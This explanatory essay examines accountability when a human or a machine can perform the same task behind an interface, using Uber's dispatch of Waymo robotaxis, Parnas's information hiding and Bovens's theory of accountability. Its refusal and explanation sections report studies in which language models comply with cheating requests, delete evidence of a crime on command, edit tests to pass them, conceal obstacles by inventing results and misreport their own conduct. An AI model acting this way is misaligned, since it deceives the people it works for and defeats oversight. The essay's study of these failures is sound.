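# Accountability When People and Machines Are Interchangeable in Automated Systems

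## Tasks that either a person or a machine can perform

Some services specify a task's inputs and required outputs but not who or what does the work. A person can then do the job on one occasion and a machine on the next, with no change in the customer's request. For example, the ride-hailing company Uber now meets the same request in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, with either a human driver or a driverless car from Waymo, the self-driving subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. This raises a problem of accountability, because it leaves open who must explain what went wrong on a trip, to whom, and with what at stake.

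When a rider in Austin requests an UberX, Uber's standard ride, Uber may offer a self-driving Waymo if one is free nearby. The rider has to accept before the car sets off. A rider who declines or does not confirm automatically gets a human driver. According to Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026), the fare is the same either way. Three other ride types work the same way, but airport trips and teenagers' accounts do not, according to Uber's *Your autonomous ride is arriving now*. After either kind of ride, the app prompts the rider for a rating.

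Several companies share the work of providing driverless rides through Uber. The arrangement Waymo (2024) announced made Uber responsible for dispatching, cleaning and repairing the cars and running the depots. Waymo kept the testing and operation of the driving system, roadside assistance and part of rider support. A third company, Avomo, cleans, maintains and charges the cars, as Axios' *Uber riders might find no one in the driver's seat* reported when the service opened in Austin in March 2025. The service opened in Atlanta that June.

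The arrangement is still in place in late 2026. In early November, EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026) described Uber as the only app riders in Austin and Atlanta can use to book a Waymo. Popa reported in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026) that Waymo has given Uber notice that it will open its own app in both cities in January 2028. Uber expects to keep the current cars on its platform until at least May 2028, according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*.

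Waymo wants its own app because booking through a partner can bring either a human driver or a Waymo. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told Bloomberg that this had been "a little bit of a crapshoot", since riders could not know which would come (remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly*, 2026). Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had presented the same mixture as a selling point. At a Goldman Sachs conference in 2024, he described a "hybrid network" that could be part autonomous and part "manned" at peak times, as Fortune (2024) reported.

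### Hiding how the work is done

The idea behind the ride comes from programming and is older than either company. An *interface* is a fixed specification of what a task takes in and what it must return. The *performer* is whoever or whatever carries out the task. In software the performer is a piece of code, and programmers wanted to be able to replace one piece without rewriting the rest.

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small program into modules. The program read lines of text, rotated each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and printed all the rotations in alphabetical order. Most programmers would have made one module for each step (reading, rotating, sorting and printing) and another to control them. But these modules all depended on exactly how the text was stored in memory, so storing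 it differently meant changing every one of them. In the other version, only one module depended on how the text was stored. The rest used functions such as CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character number c of word w in line r, so a programmer could change the storage by changing only that one module.

Under the principle Parnas called "information hiding", each module hides some design decision from all the others, and its interface reveals as little as possible about its inner workings. Parnas thought that even his better version revealed too much. The interface of its rotating module guaranteed a particular order for the rotations, which the program did not need, and this ruled out some good ways of doing the work. He classed this as a design error. Similarly, every extra guarantee in the interface for a ride excludes some performers. If UberX guaranteed help with suitcases as well as a car,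 a trip and a price, a Waymo could not provide it.

Parnas also defined a module as a "responsibility assignment" rather than a piece of program, meaning a division of labour among programmers, not an assignment of blame. But a 1970 textbook by Gouthier and Pont, which he quoted, listed the ability to trace an error to the module that caused it as an advantage of modules. That is a reasonable hope within a program, because the same code usually runs behind an interface from one call to the next. An UberX request may go to a person at one time and a machine at another, so anyone tracing an error first needs a record of which one handled the request.

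Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark extended the idea from software to products and whole industries in *Design Rules: The Power of Modularity* (2000). They separated hidden modules, whose designers can make their own decisions, from the visible "design rules" that all the designers must follow for the parts to fit together. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* summarizes this distinction. *Design Rules* also explains why a company would use modules. Suppose engineers attempt a redesign that is as likely to turn out worse as better. If the product is one block, they must accept or reject the whole redesign. If it consists of *j* independent modules of equal size, they can keep the modules that improved and discard the other changes. In the book's simplest model, the expected gain is then √*j* times as large, so dividing a product into four modules doubles the expected gain from the same effort.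 The model leaves out the cost of writing and enforcing the rules, which can be high in practice.

*Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) lists coping with future uncertainty among the purposes of modular design, along with managing complexity and letting people work in parallel. Uber's position fits that purpose well, because Uber does not have to know how soon driverless cars will be good enough or whose will be best. In June 2026, Uber and Waymo ended their partnership in Phoenix, Arizona, where Uber had a pilot of just over a dozen Waymo cars, and Uber began preparing to launch there with another supplier (Babu, *Uber, Waymo end robotaxi partnership in Phoenix*, 2026).

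All of this concerned code and machine parts until 2005, when Amazon put people behind the interface by opening Mechanical Turk. It is a marketplace where software can order small jobs, such as labeling a photograph or transcribing a receipt. It is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human player hidden inside, and Amazon's slogan was "artificial artificial intelligence". A customer, whom Amazon calls a requester, writes the instructions, sets the answer format, payment and time limit, and posts the task by hand or from a program. A worker accepts the task and does it, and the answer comes back as data, as it would from a function.

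The requester can then approve or reject the work, and the worker is not paid for rejected work. The requester normally sees the worker only as an ID of letters and digits, and the system does not require the requester to hear the worker's side before deciding.

### The argument of uber.drive

Peter Reinhardt, a founder of the software company Segment, turned to the ride itself in a 2015 essay. He reduced Uber to one line of pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program:

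`uber.drive(card, pointA, pointB)`

The function takes a payment card, a starting point and a destination, and as a result a person drives across town. Reinhardt based a rather gloomy argument on that line, and some steps of the argument have held up better than others.

Reinhardt described companies like Uber as putting a layer of software between the customer and the worker. It has three parts: an app for the customer, a programming interface (an API) that dispatches the worker, and another app through which the worker carries out the job. This layer does much of what middle managers used to do, so the company can manage without them. Reinhardt objected that this also removes the career ladder. Driving for Uber does not train anyone to work at Uber's offices, and drivers hardly ever get to know the people who write the software. He therefore divided the workforce into jobs above the API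 and jobs below it. Drivers had often told him how much they valued working when they liked, and he did not dispute that, but he worried about their prospects for advancement.

He next claimed that the interface makes the people behind it anonymous. None of the three inputs refers to a driver, and any driver will do for the caller. This is true of the line of code but goes too far as a description of Uber, since the app shows the rider a driver's name, photograph and number plate, and the company knows much more. The interface does let the rider get the ride without needing to know anything about the driver. Accountability depends greatly on whether a performer is unknown only to the customer or to everybody.

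Reinhardt also expected the layer to thicken as programmers combined several of these services. A program might buy a house through one interface and hire an assistant through another to manage the renovation. The caller is then also a machine, so no person on the requesting side notices how the work went.

A company that controls such an interface profits whenever the task gets cheaper, so the engineers above the interface have every reason to automate the jobs below it. Reinhardt ended by predicting that driving would vanish as an occupation almost overnight once self-driving cars were on the road.

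He was right about the incentive. In August 2026, Khosrowshahi told investors that Uber expected to commit more than $10 billion to autonomous vehicles over the coming years (Yildirim, *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*, 2026). A union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta says Waymo's cars are already lowering its members' pay (Landymore, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, 2026). The union has a stake in the matter, but Uber itself lists the number of autonomous vehicles on the road among the factors that make drivers' earnings fluctuate.

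The essay was wrong to say "overnight". Eleven years later, Waymo has roughly 4,000 cars and makes more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 American cities, according to Bloomberg figures reproduced by Slashdot. In Austin and Atlanta, it still works alongside human drivers.

Reinhardt also assumed that the companies controlling the interface would automate the work themselves. Uber tried, but then sold its self-driving division (Fortune, 2025), and it now gets driverless rides from other companies, including Waymo. The company that takes the request therefore did not build the machine that carries it out, and after an accident Uber has the record of the booking while Waymo has the record of the driving.

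### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an *actor* and a *forum*. This definition is more useful here than the looser everyday sense, in which accountability often means blame. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, an employer, a professional body or the press. The consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation. An actor is still accountable if no consequences follow, as long as they could.

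Suppose that the car clips a cyclist while pulling in at the end of the trip. If a person was driving, the driver is the obvious actor. A police officer can ask whether the driver checked the mirror, and can disbelieve the answer. Uber can ask too, and can remove the driver from the app. If the car was a Waymo, nobody in it was driving, so someone at the company has to explain what happened, probably from sensor records. The police force or regulator hearing the explanation must be able to understand those records, and any penalty falls on a firm.

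By Bovens's definition, the rating screen provides only part of accountability. A rider who gives two stars passes judgement, and a driver with enough low ratings can lose the work. But no one asks for an explanation or has to give one. The missing part is *answerability*, which means giving reasons and evidence for what one did.

Moral responsibility, unlike accountability, concerns whether someone deserves blame, which usually depends on what they knew and could control. A driver who looked properly but hit a cyclist they could not have seen coming out from behind a van is still accountable, because they owe the police an explanation, but on most views they are not to blame.

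*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for the harm, and it can be separate from both. The law may require a company to compensate the cyclist even though none of its staff did anything wrong. An insurer that had no part in causing the harm may then make the payment, and the cyclist may still not have an explanation.

*Monitoring* means collecting information on how a task is done or how it turned out. Uber monitors both kinds of ride by logging the route and collecting the rating. Waymo also has cameras inside its cars. According to Uber, Waymo uses them to check that the cars are clean, find lost property and help in emergencies. Monitoring doesn't make anyone accountable until a forum obtains the information and asks about it.

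*Oversight* is monitoring with the power to correct or stop the performer. Quartz (2026) lists real-time oversight of the cars among Waymo's duties. Reading a route log a week later is only monitoring, because it is too late to intervene. Oversight also differs from accountability in that it acts on conduct as it happens, whereas Bovens's forum mostly reviews past conduct.

In a chain of organisations, the *accountability boundary* is the place where evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility lie. It may differ from the place where one company hands the task to another. For example, Uber hands a trip to Waymo when it dispatches the car, but a rider who needs help during the journey can contact support through either Uber's app or Waymo's screen in the car. The rider's choice doesn't determine which company must explain a collision.

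An *automated driving system*, or ADS, is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within set conditions. SAE International, which writes technical standards for the vehicle industry, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person has to supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person has to be ready to take over when it signals. At Level 4, where Waymo's cars operate, the system does all the driving and, if something fails, brings the car to a safe state without needing anyone to take the wheel. Level 4 systems work only within limits such as a mapped area or certain weather; in Austin, the service began with 37 square miles, according to Uber (2025). Level 5 would have no such limits.

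A Level 4 car may carry only passengers, who can take any seat but the driver's. A rider who requests an UberX still pays the UberX fare and reaches the destination. If the request and the result are the same whether a person or a machine drives, which parts of accountability also stay the same?

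## What interchangeability requires and what the interface leaves out

Whether a person and a machine are interchangeable depends on how much has to match. Two performers are *interchangeable in output* if both meet the specification. A human driver and a Waymo both do so for an UberX trip between two addresses in central Austin, since either will deliver the rider for the quoted fare. Two performers are *interchangeable in accountability* only if they also match in what the specification omits: whether they can refuse an improper request, explain afterwards what happened, notice things nobody planned for, and be punished, and whether they fail independently of other performers.

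Nobody had to write these properties down while every performer was a person. Any licensed driver can refuse to speed, give a police officer an account of a crash, smell smoke, and lose the licence. One driver's bad morning does not make the next driver err. Reinhardt's `uber.drive` specifies none of this, but every ride came with it. Once a machine can take the same request, each property may or may not hold. The machine may do better on some of them, since a sensor record can be far more exact than a driver's memory. But an investigator then has to read data instead of questioning a witness, so the two performers still differ.

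### The economists' formula

Economists who study automation work with interchangeability in output, and they define it precisely. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, treat an economy's output as the result of many tasks, some of which machines can do. With the letters changed slightly, the output of such a task is

`y(x) = a_L(x)·l(x) + a_K(x)·k(x)`

Here *x* is the task, *y(x)* is how much of it gets done, *l(x)* is the amount of labour assigned to it, and *k(x)* is the amount of capital, meaning machines. The productivities *a_L(x)* and *a_K(x)* are how much of the task one unit of labour and one unit of capital produce. Suppose a driver completes 2 trips an hour and a driverless car 1.5. Ten hours of drivers and twenty hours of cars then produce 2 × 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 50 trips. If three driver-hours drop out, four more car-hours replace the six lost trips, however many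 hours of each the company already uses. Economists call inputs that can replace each other at a fixed rate *perfect substitutes*, and the formula expresses this by adding the labour and capital terms.

A competitive firm then picks whichever performer costs less per unit of the task. If an hour of labour costs *W* and an hour of a machine costs *R*, a unit costs *W*/*a_L* with labour and *R*/*a_K* with the machine. The trip costs $12 with the driver paid $24 an hour and $10 with the car at $15 an hour, so the firm sends cars.

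This formula does not include accountability. Suppose the drivers can explain a collision and the cars cannot. Both productivities stay the same, because productivity is measured in completed trips, and neither price changes unless somebody charges for the difference. A driver and a car could differ in all five omitted properties and still be identical in the model.

That is not a flaw in a model built to explain wages. In *Tasks At Work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) call perfect substitution within a task "a simplifying, but not implausible, assumption". They point out that many new machines work with little human involvement, while programming, maintaining and servicing them are separate tasks that still need people. Economists still use the assumption for tasks that machines can do, as in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026).

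The remark about separate tasks suggests that one could include accountability by treating answering for a ride as a separate task, which people keep doing after machines take over the driving. But this changes the cost comparison, because a driver does both tasks for one wage, while the car only drives. If staff who can answer for the car add $3 a trip, its $10 trip costs $13, and the $12 driver is cheaper. A firm that can get away without such staff will still send cars.

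Acemoglu and Restrepo name subsidies to capital as one cause of excessive automation, and letting firms automate without paying for accountability would have much the same effect. It would matter most for what they call "so-so" technologies, which are just productive enough for firms to adopt. Because these technologies save firms little, leaving out even a small cost can change whether a firm adopts them.

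An early survey gives little reason to expect customers to demand accountability themselves. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) collected 992 usable responses about 100 tasks. Respondents rated a task on several statements, including that someone must be held accountable if it goes wrong, and then chose how much of the task to give to an AI. On average, they did not want full automation for any task. Their choices correlated significantly with their trust in the machine, but not with their ratings of accountability. The evidence is thin because the survey dates from 2019 and had only about ten responses per task, split between two versions.

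### Refusing

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested refusal in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* by giving people and machines the same dishonest instructions. The task was to report ten die rolls, each paying 1 cent for a one, 2 cents for a two and so on. The researchers recruited 390 "principals", who would receive this money. Each principal wrote two sets of instructions for reporting the rolls, one for a human agent and one for a chatbot. An instruction to report a six every time counted as a request for full cheating.

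Another 975 people served as the human agents, and each carried out four sets of instructions. For one of the four, chosen at random, an agent earned 5 cents for every report that matched the principal's wishes, so refusing to cheat could cost up to 50 cents. The machine agent was at first GPT-4, and the researchers later added GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. They also gave people the instructions meant for machines, and machines the instructions meant for people, without telling either. The results held, so the difference came from the performer, not the wording. This design comes about as close as an experiment can to sending the same request through one interface to both kinds of performer.

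People and machines both overwhelmingly complied when principals asked for honesty, but about half of the people refused when principals asked for full cheating. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating, and each of the other three models complied with 98%.

Köbis and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a tax task. The principals had earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35% of it in tax, which would go to the Red Cross. Again they told an agent how much to declare, and 869 people served as human agents. When the instruction was to declare nothing, human agents obeyed in 26% of cases and machines in 61%. Both declared the full income in 35% of cases. Human agents declared part of it in 39% of cases, and machines did so in 4%. In this task, human agents were more likely than machines to comply partially, but no more likely to refuse outright.

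The researchers think people refused because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, or having others see them that way. That is plausible, but the experiments show only that people and machines behaved differently, not why.

The design of the interface also affected what people asked for. In a separate experiment with 597 people, 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Among those who had to give a machine an explicit rule for every number, about 75% asked for honest reports. The share fell to about half when people chose training examples instead, and to about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results. An interface lets the caller request work without knowing how it gets done, and in these experiments that made it easier to ask for cheating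 without spelling it out.

The four models are old by now. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, gave 16 models a much more serious request, ten times each. In the scenario, the head of a company appears to have injured a whistleblower and orders an AI agent to delete the victim's messages. Twelve models obeyed in at least half the runs. GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the victim every time. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with nearly every request to misreport die rolls. A buyer therefore cannot infer from a model's refusal to cover up a violent crime that it will also refuse to help with petty cheating.

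Newer models differ even more from one another when they have a chance to cheat without being asked to. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated on the task, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 45% of cases when a fellow agent was honest and in 98% when it was dishonest. Neither this test nor Rivasseau's had a human group, so they don't show whether the gap between people and machines has narrowed. The results suggest that replacing one machine with another can change conduct as much as replacing a person with a machine.

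These machines all take instructions in words, but a driving system mostly does not. A rider who is late can offer a human driver $20 to speed, and some drivers would accept. The Uber app gives the rider no way to make that offer to a Waymo, so the Waymo is more reliable than a human driver in this respect. But replacing the driver also removes the driver's power to refuse the company. A driver can see that the road is icy and stay home, while a driverless car goes out unless someone at the company has decided it shouldn't or has programmed it to stop.

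### Explaining, noticing and being sanctioned

Current models are poor at explaining their own misconduct. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers gave models programming tasks that they could not complete honestly. Some models edited the test file or wrote code just to pass a faulty test. Three of them cheated 264 times and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 72 cases (27%). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

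These figures are a reason not to accept a machine's own account as the explanation owed to a forum, although people lie about their work too and the figures include no human comparison. An investigator needs records that do not depend on the performer's honesty. A driverless car can supply many of these, but a record of where the car was and what its sensors detected does not by itself explain why the system pulled out.

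Unexpected events are harder still, because a performer can meet the specification without dealing with them. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 language models on tasks that contained an obstacle. Instead of reporting the obstacle, the models typically guessed the result, used a different source from the one requested, or made up a file. The caller got back something of the right form and had no reason to look further. A ride can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose a passenger becomes confused during the trip and gets out at the right address without knowing where they are. The app would show the trip as complete. A human driver might have noticed and phoned someone. A Waymo has cameras inside, but they help only if a person or a program is watching for that kind of trouble at the time.

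A court can fine or jail a human driver, and the state can take away the driver's licence, but a driving system has no money or freedom to lose. A regulator can order the cars off the road, but Waymo then bears the loss, and whether that makes the company more careful depends largely on liability rules.

### Failing together

The last property the interface leaves out cannot be seen in any single ride. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and Waymo's cars have sometimes failed to do so. A hypothetical city has 1,000 such encounters a day, and each of its drivers wrongly passes the bus once in 1,000 encounters on average. If their errors are independent, the daily number of errors has a mean of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or almost exactly 1.

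Suppose software replaced the drivers, and it handled every bus correctly on most days but failed at every bus on one day in 1,000. The mean is still 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 error a day, but the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 32. A specification that allowed one error per 1,000 encounters would accept both the drivers and the software.

| | Independent drivers | Software that fails everywhere at once |
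|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation per day | about 1 | about 32 |
| Chance of a day without errors | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a year without errors | practically zero | 69% |
| Average errors per year | 365 | 365 |
| Standard deviation per year | about 19 | about 604 |

Both cases are extremes, since fog affects all human drivers at once and a real software flaw seldom shows up in every encounter. If errors in any two encounters on the same day have correlation ρ, the number of errors in *n* encounters with error rate *p* has variance *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. The drivers in the example have ρ = 0 and the software has ρ = 1. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the daily standard deviation from 1 to more than 3, because it applies to so many pairs of encounters.

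The most dangerous effect is on detection. Suppose a regulator watches the software for a year before approving it. There is a 69% chance that the software will pass all 365,000 buses correctly. By a common rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Counting every encounter as a trial gives a bound of about 1 in 120,000, when the true rate is 1 in 1,000. This is a mistake because the software had only 365 independent trials, one for each day, which support a bound of about 1 in 120.

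The bad day, however, is obvious when it comes. The human errors are easy to count in total but hard to trace to a cause. If each of 1,000 drivers meets one bus a day, each will make an error roughly once in three years, which is too rare for a supervisor to tell a careless driver from an unlucky one.

An insurer covering the drivers for a year can expect about 365 errors and will rarely see more than 420. With the software, most years bring no errors, but there is a 5% chance of two or more bad days, so the insurer needs enough money to cover at least 2,000 errors. Taking on more customers doesn't help if they all run the same software. Doubling the number of encounters doubles the standard deviation of the software's yearly errors, but raises it by only about 40% for independent drivers. The insurer would have to spread the risk over cars with different software, or pass part of it on.

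Software errors are easier to correct than those of human drivers. The software's first bad day comes after 1,000 days on average, and by then the human drivers have also made about 1,000 errors. If engineers find the flaw and fix it in every car that night, this kind of error stops, while the drivers go on making one a day because nobody can retrain them all overnight. A person who notices the failure early and halts the fleet after 50 encounters also prevents the other 950 errors. But an update can also introduce a new flaw into every car, so the advantage lasts only as long as the company tests its updates well.

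### What Uber keeps for human drivers

Uber's rules treat a Waymo as a partial substitute for a human driver. Uber says Waymo rides exclude airport trips, teen accounts, and the ride types UberXL, UberX Share and Uber Premier. It also tells riders to leave pets other than service animals at home, and to bring and fit their own child seat for passengers under eight. The substitution therefore runs mainly one way, because a Waymo can take only some of the requests that a human driver can. Uber also sends a human driver by default if a rider ignores the offer of a Waymo, which would be unnecessary if the two were perfect substitutes.

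Uber does not say why it excludes Waymos from some types of ride, and its reasons are probably mixed. A Waymo on Uber holds at most four riders, which rules out the larger UberXL for reasons unrelated to accountability. The exclusion of teenagers, and of strangers sharing a car, seems more connected to what the interface leaves out, because a driver is an adult in the car who can notice trouble and step in.

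But the technology does not fix these limits. Williams reported in *Local Waymo service now available to teens ages 13-17* that Waymo's own service carries 13- to 17-year-olds in Nashville and Phoenix. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), it began serving San Antonio's airport in October with the support of the city's airport director. Uber's list is thus good evidence that the companies consider substitution incomplete for now, but weaker evidence of which missing property concerns them.

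### Writing the missing properties into the specification

An engineer might reply that the specification requires too little. Besides the ride, the function could return a record of the trip, a report within an hour of any incident, and the name of an insured company that accepts responsibility. Any performer that met these terms would be interchangeable in accountability too, and the distinction between the two grades would disappear.

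This works well for some of the properties. A contract can require insurance, a deposit or a guarantor, which covers the financial side of sanctions. It can also require evidence good enough to reconstruct a crash. A Waymo could meet that term with its sensor records, and a human driver could meet it with dashboard camera footage and a statement.

Refusal is more difficult, and Köbis and colleagues suggest why. They added three warnings to the models' instructions, either at the system level, where a company deploying a model sets its standing rules, or at the end of the principal's own text. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. Another said that inaccurate reporting of die rolls was dishonest. The most effective was a flat prohibition at the end of the principal's text: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances".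 In the die-roll task, it was the only warning that stopped the three newer models from mostly complying. Writing it required knowing beforehand exactly what the models would be asked to lie about. It also worked best in the text that the would-be cheat controls, where the researchers admit it is unlikely to appear in practice.

A clause such as "Report anything unusual" is reasonable and easy to write but hard to enforce, because if no report arrives, the caller cannot tell whether nothing unusual happened or nobody noticed. Guo and colleagues tried to reduce concealment by changing the models' instructions, but got only limited improvement.

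Explanation is limited in a similar way. A forum in Bovens's sense can ask questions that nobody foresaw, and a fixed set of returned data may not contain the answers. The specification could sensibly require a person to answer follow-up questions, but then a machine could no longer meet it alone.

The specification of a ride cannot cover independence. In the school-bus example, the software may drive every trip correctly for years, and no term about a single trip would reveal that all the cars share a flaw. Uber would need a rule about the whole fleet, such as requiring suppliers to install updates on a few cars first, or allowing no single company's software to drive more than half the cars.

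As Parnas pointed out, each guarantee added to an interface also excludes some performers. Uber would exclude most human drivers if it required a full sensor record of every trip, and every Waymo if it required an eyewitness account from the driver's seat. A company that wants to keep both kinds of performer therefore has to state what the evidence must establish without specifying its form. Somebody then has to judge whether a driver's recollection and a file of sensor data establish it equally well.

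## Who answers for the result when work crosses an interface

A human driver who hits a cyclist can usually describe most of what led to the crash, because they watched the road, chose the speed and pressed the brake. An Uber driver often maintains the car too. In a driverless ride, several companies share this work, and each sees only part of it.

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) on a wet road when a cyclist stops ahead. The driving software calculates stopping distances using a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. The carmaker promised that figure for tyres with at least 3 mm of tread, but the depot's contract lets tyres wear down to 1.6 mm, and at that depth the car brakes at only 5. Stopping from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, so the software calculates that the car needs 225/14, or about 16 metres, and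 starts braking 18 metres from the cyclist. The car actually needs 225/10, or 22.5 metres, so it hits the cyclist at about 15 mph, even though nobody has broken a contract.

This invented crash illustrates an argument that modular design weakens answerability:

1. Each party knows only its own part of the work.
2. Customers judge each party on its own output.
3. Harm can come from the way the parts combine, even if each part meets its specification.
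4. Therefore, nobody can give a full account of the harm.

Parties often know little about each other's work. This is partly by design, since Parnas's information hiding was meant to spare programmers the details of other modules. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers of AI systems tend to keep their knowledge of risks to themselves, and may not realise that they have created one. *Position is Power* (2025) describes chatbots where several companies in a chain can each add standing instructions to the same language model. Each company sees only its own instructions, although the others' instructions can change the answers its customers get.

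The second premise is about incentives. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that modularity can lead companies to take responsibility only for the components they control and to ignore harm elsewhere. In the example, the depot passes its inspections at 1.6 mm and isn't paid to check how the software brakes.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that nobody can put the partial accounts together. An investigator with the depot's tyre records, the carmaker's specification and the car's braking log could explain this crash in an afternoon. Getting that explanation depends on whether the records exist and fit together, and whether anyone has the power to demand them all.

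### Many hands and broken feedback

The difficulty is older than software. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. This became known as the *problem of many hands*. The usual solutions were to blame whoever was at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and proposed asking what each official had caused and whether they had acted willingly.

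That approach works better for narrow questions than for broad ones. Thompson (2014) pointed out in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that an investigator may find nobody who caused an oil spill but still find the people who skipped a safety precaution while drilling the well. Even then, the damage can far exceed what those people can fairly be blamed for. He therefore recommended making named people responsible for overseeing the structure itself, so that if it fails again, everyone knows who should have fixed it. He admitted the irony that this involves even more people. In the tyre example, such a person would check that the depot's limit matched the carmaker's.

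Thompson also criticised the 9/11 Commission for avoiding names. Its report stated that "information was not shared", so reformers could not tell from it who had failed to share the information or which jobs to change. An investigator may have good reasons not to punish anyone, but still needs to find out who did what.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restates the essay's four levels of the problem. First, often no one in a company is responsible for every decision about a program. Second, different teams write its modules. Third, the program depends on other programs. Fourth, when software runs a physical machine, it can be hard to tell whether the code, the machine or the interface between them caused the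 harm, as in the tyre crash.

Cooper and colleagues add that when software replaces people, the accountability those people bore may disappear too. But they consider tracing harm through ready-made AI components a technical problem that engineers can solve, which is a reason to doubt the missing premise.

Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, describes a more troubling arrangement, the *accountability sink*, in his book *The Unaccountability Machine*. In an interview, Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he explained that it is a mechanism that produces a decision with no identifiable human owner. In a passage quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, he adds that a sink has to keep affected people's reactions from changing how the system works. The same page gives the example of a hotel company that cuts its cleaning staff. When a guest arrives to find the room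 not ready, the clerk can offer a voucher but has no way to tell the executive who made the cuts.

Davies set out to write about how terrible accountability sinks were, but came to think that some are necessary. A large economy cannot run on decisions that individuals make and answer for personally, and people want judges to follow written law instead of personal preferences. His main concern is broken feedback. When a rider complains that a driverless car brakes too hard, the interface has not created a sink if the complaint reaches engineers who can change the software, but it probably has if the rider only gets a refund.

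Davies also proposes a "fundamental law" that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. This is a useful warning against blaming the hotel clerk, but it is too strong for answerability, because a depot worker who cannot change the tread limit can still explain how they measured the tyres.

### Engineers who place responsibility elsewhere

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for these habits in interviews with 27 AI engineers, researchers and managers, most lasting about an hour. They recruited participants through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals from other participants. The group came from four continents and included employees of eight companies, researchers at three universities and contributors to six open-source projects. All but one were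 men.

Participants pictured their work as a supply chain, with general tools at the top and finished products at the bottom. One researcher near the top had developed a general method for improving machine-learning models. When asked about worrying uses, he could think only of ways people might abuse any machine learning. Someone near the top also compared the work to making equipment for producing pipe. If a buyer uses the equipment to make gun barrels, the equipment maker does not see how to stop it.

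An engineer in the middle of the chain had built machine-translation demonstrations from existing parts. He did not accept full responsibility for the underlying framework because it was an open-source project. He also did not think it was his job to deal with biased translations, because he believed the next engineer would know about bias and the client who put the system into service was ultimately responsible.

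Further down, a technical lead built virtual-reality services for defence clients. His company chose its customers carefully, which engineers higher up felt unable to do. Yet he was glad programme managers stood between him and the users, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". He also worried about depending on a headset and distribution platform owned by Facebook, which he did not trust.

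Distance from the user cannot be the whole explanation, because even the engineer closest to the users left part of the responsibility to colleagues. Many participants also recognised harm when they thought about their reputation or when friends asked what they did for a living. One team removed tools that would have made it easy to adapt face-detection software to identify people. An engineer on another team watched footage of garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the client's system would record their breaks as idleness. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away.

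The study shows convincingly how engineers can come to see harm as somebody else's job, but not how often they do. The sample was small and not random, and interviews record what people think of their duties, not whether anyone could explain a particular harm afterwards. The study also lacked a comparison group of engineers who built a whole product in one team. Such engineers might pass responsibility to managers or lawyers just as readily.

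Widder and Nafus suggest three possible responses. Companies could keep the division of labour but add what they know to a document that travels with the model. They could strengthen the links between them, for example with contracts and tougher questions to suppliers. Or they could abandon modularity and build each system with the people it affects. One health-care project that took the third approach needed 19 months of weekly meetings, then six more months of less frequent ones, to create a patient intake form. A robotaxi company could hardly develop tyres and brakes that way, but it could ask its depot staff about tyre tread.

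### When an interface helps to find the fault

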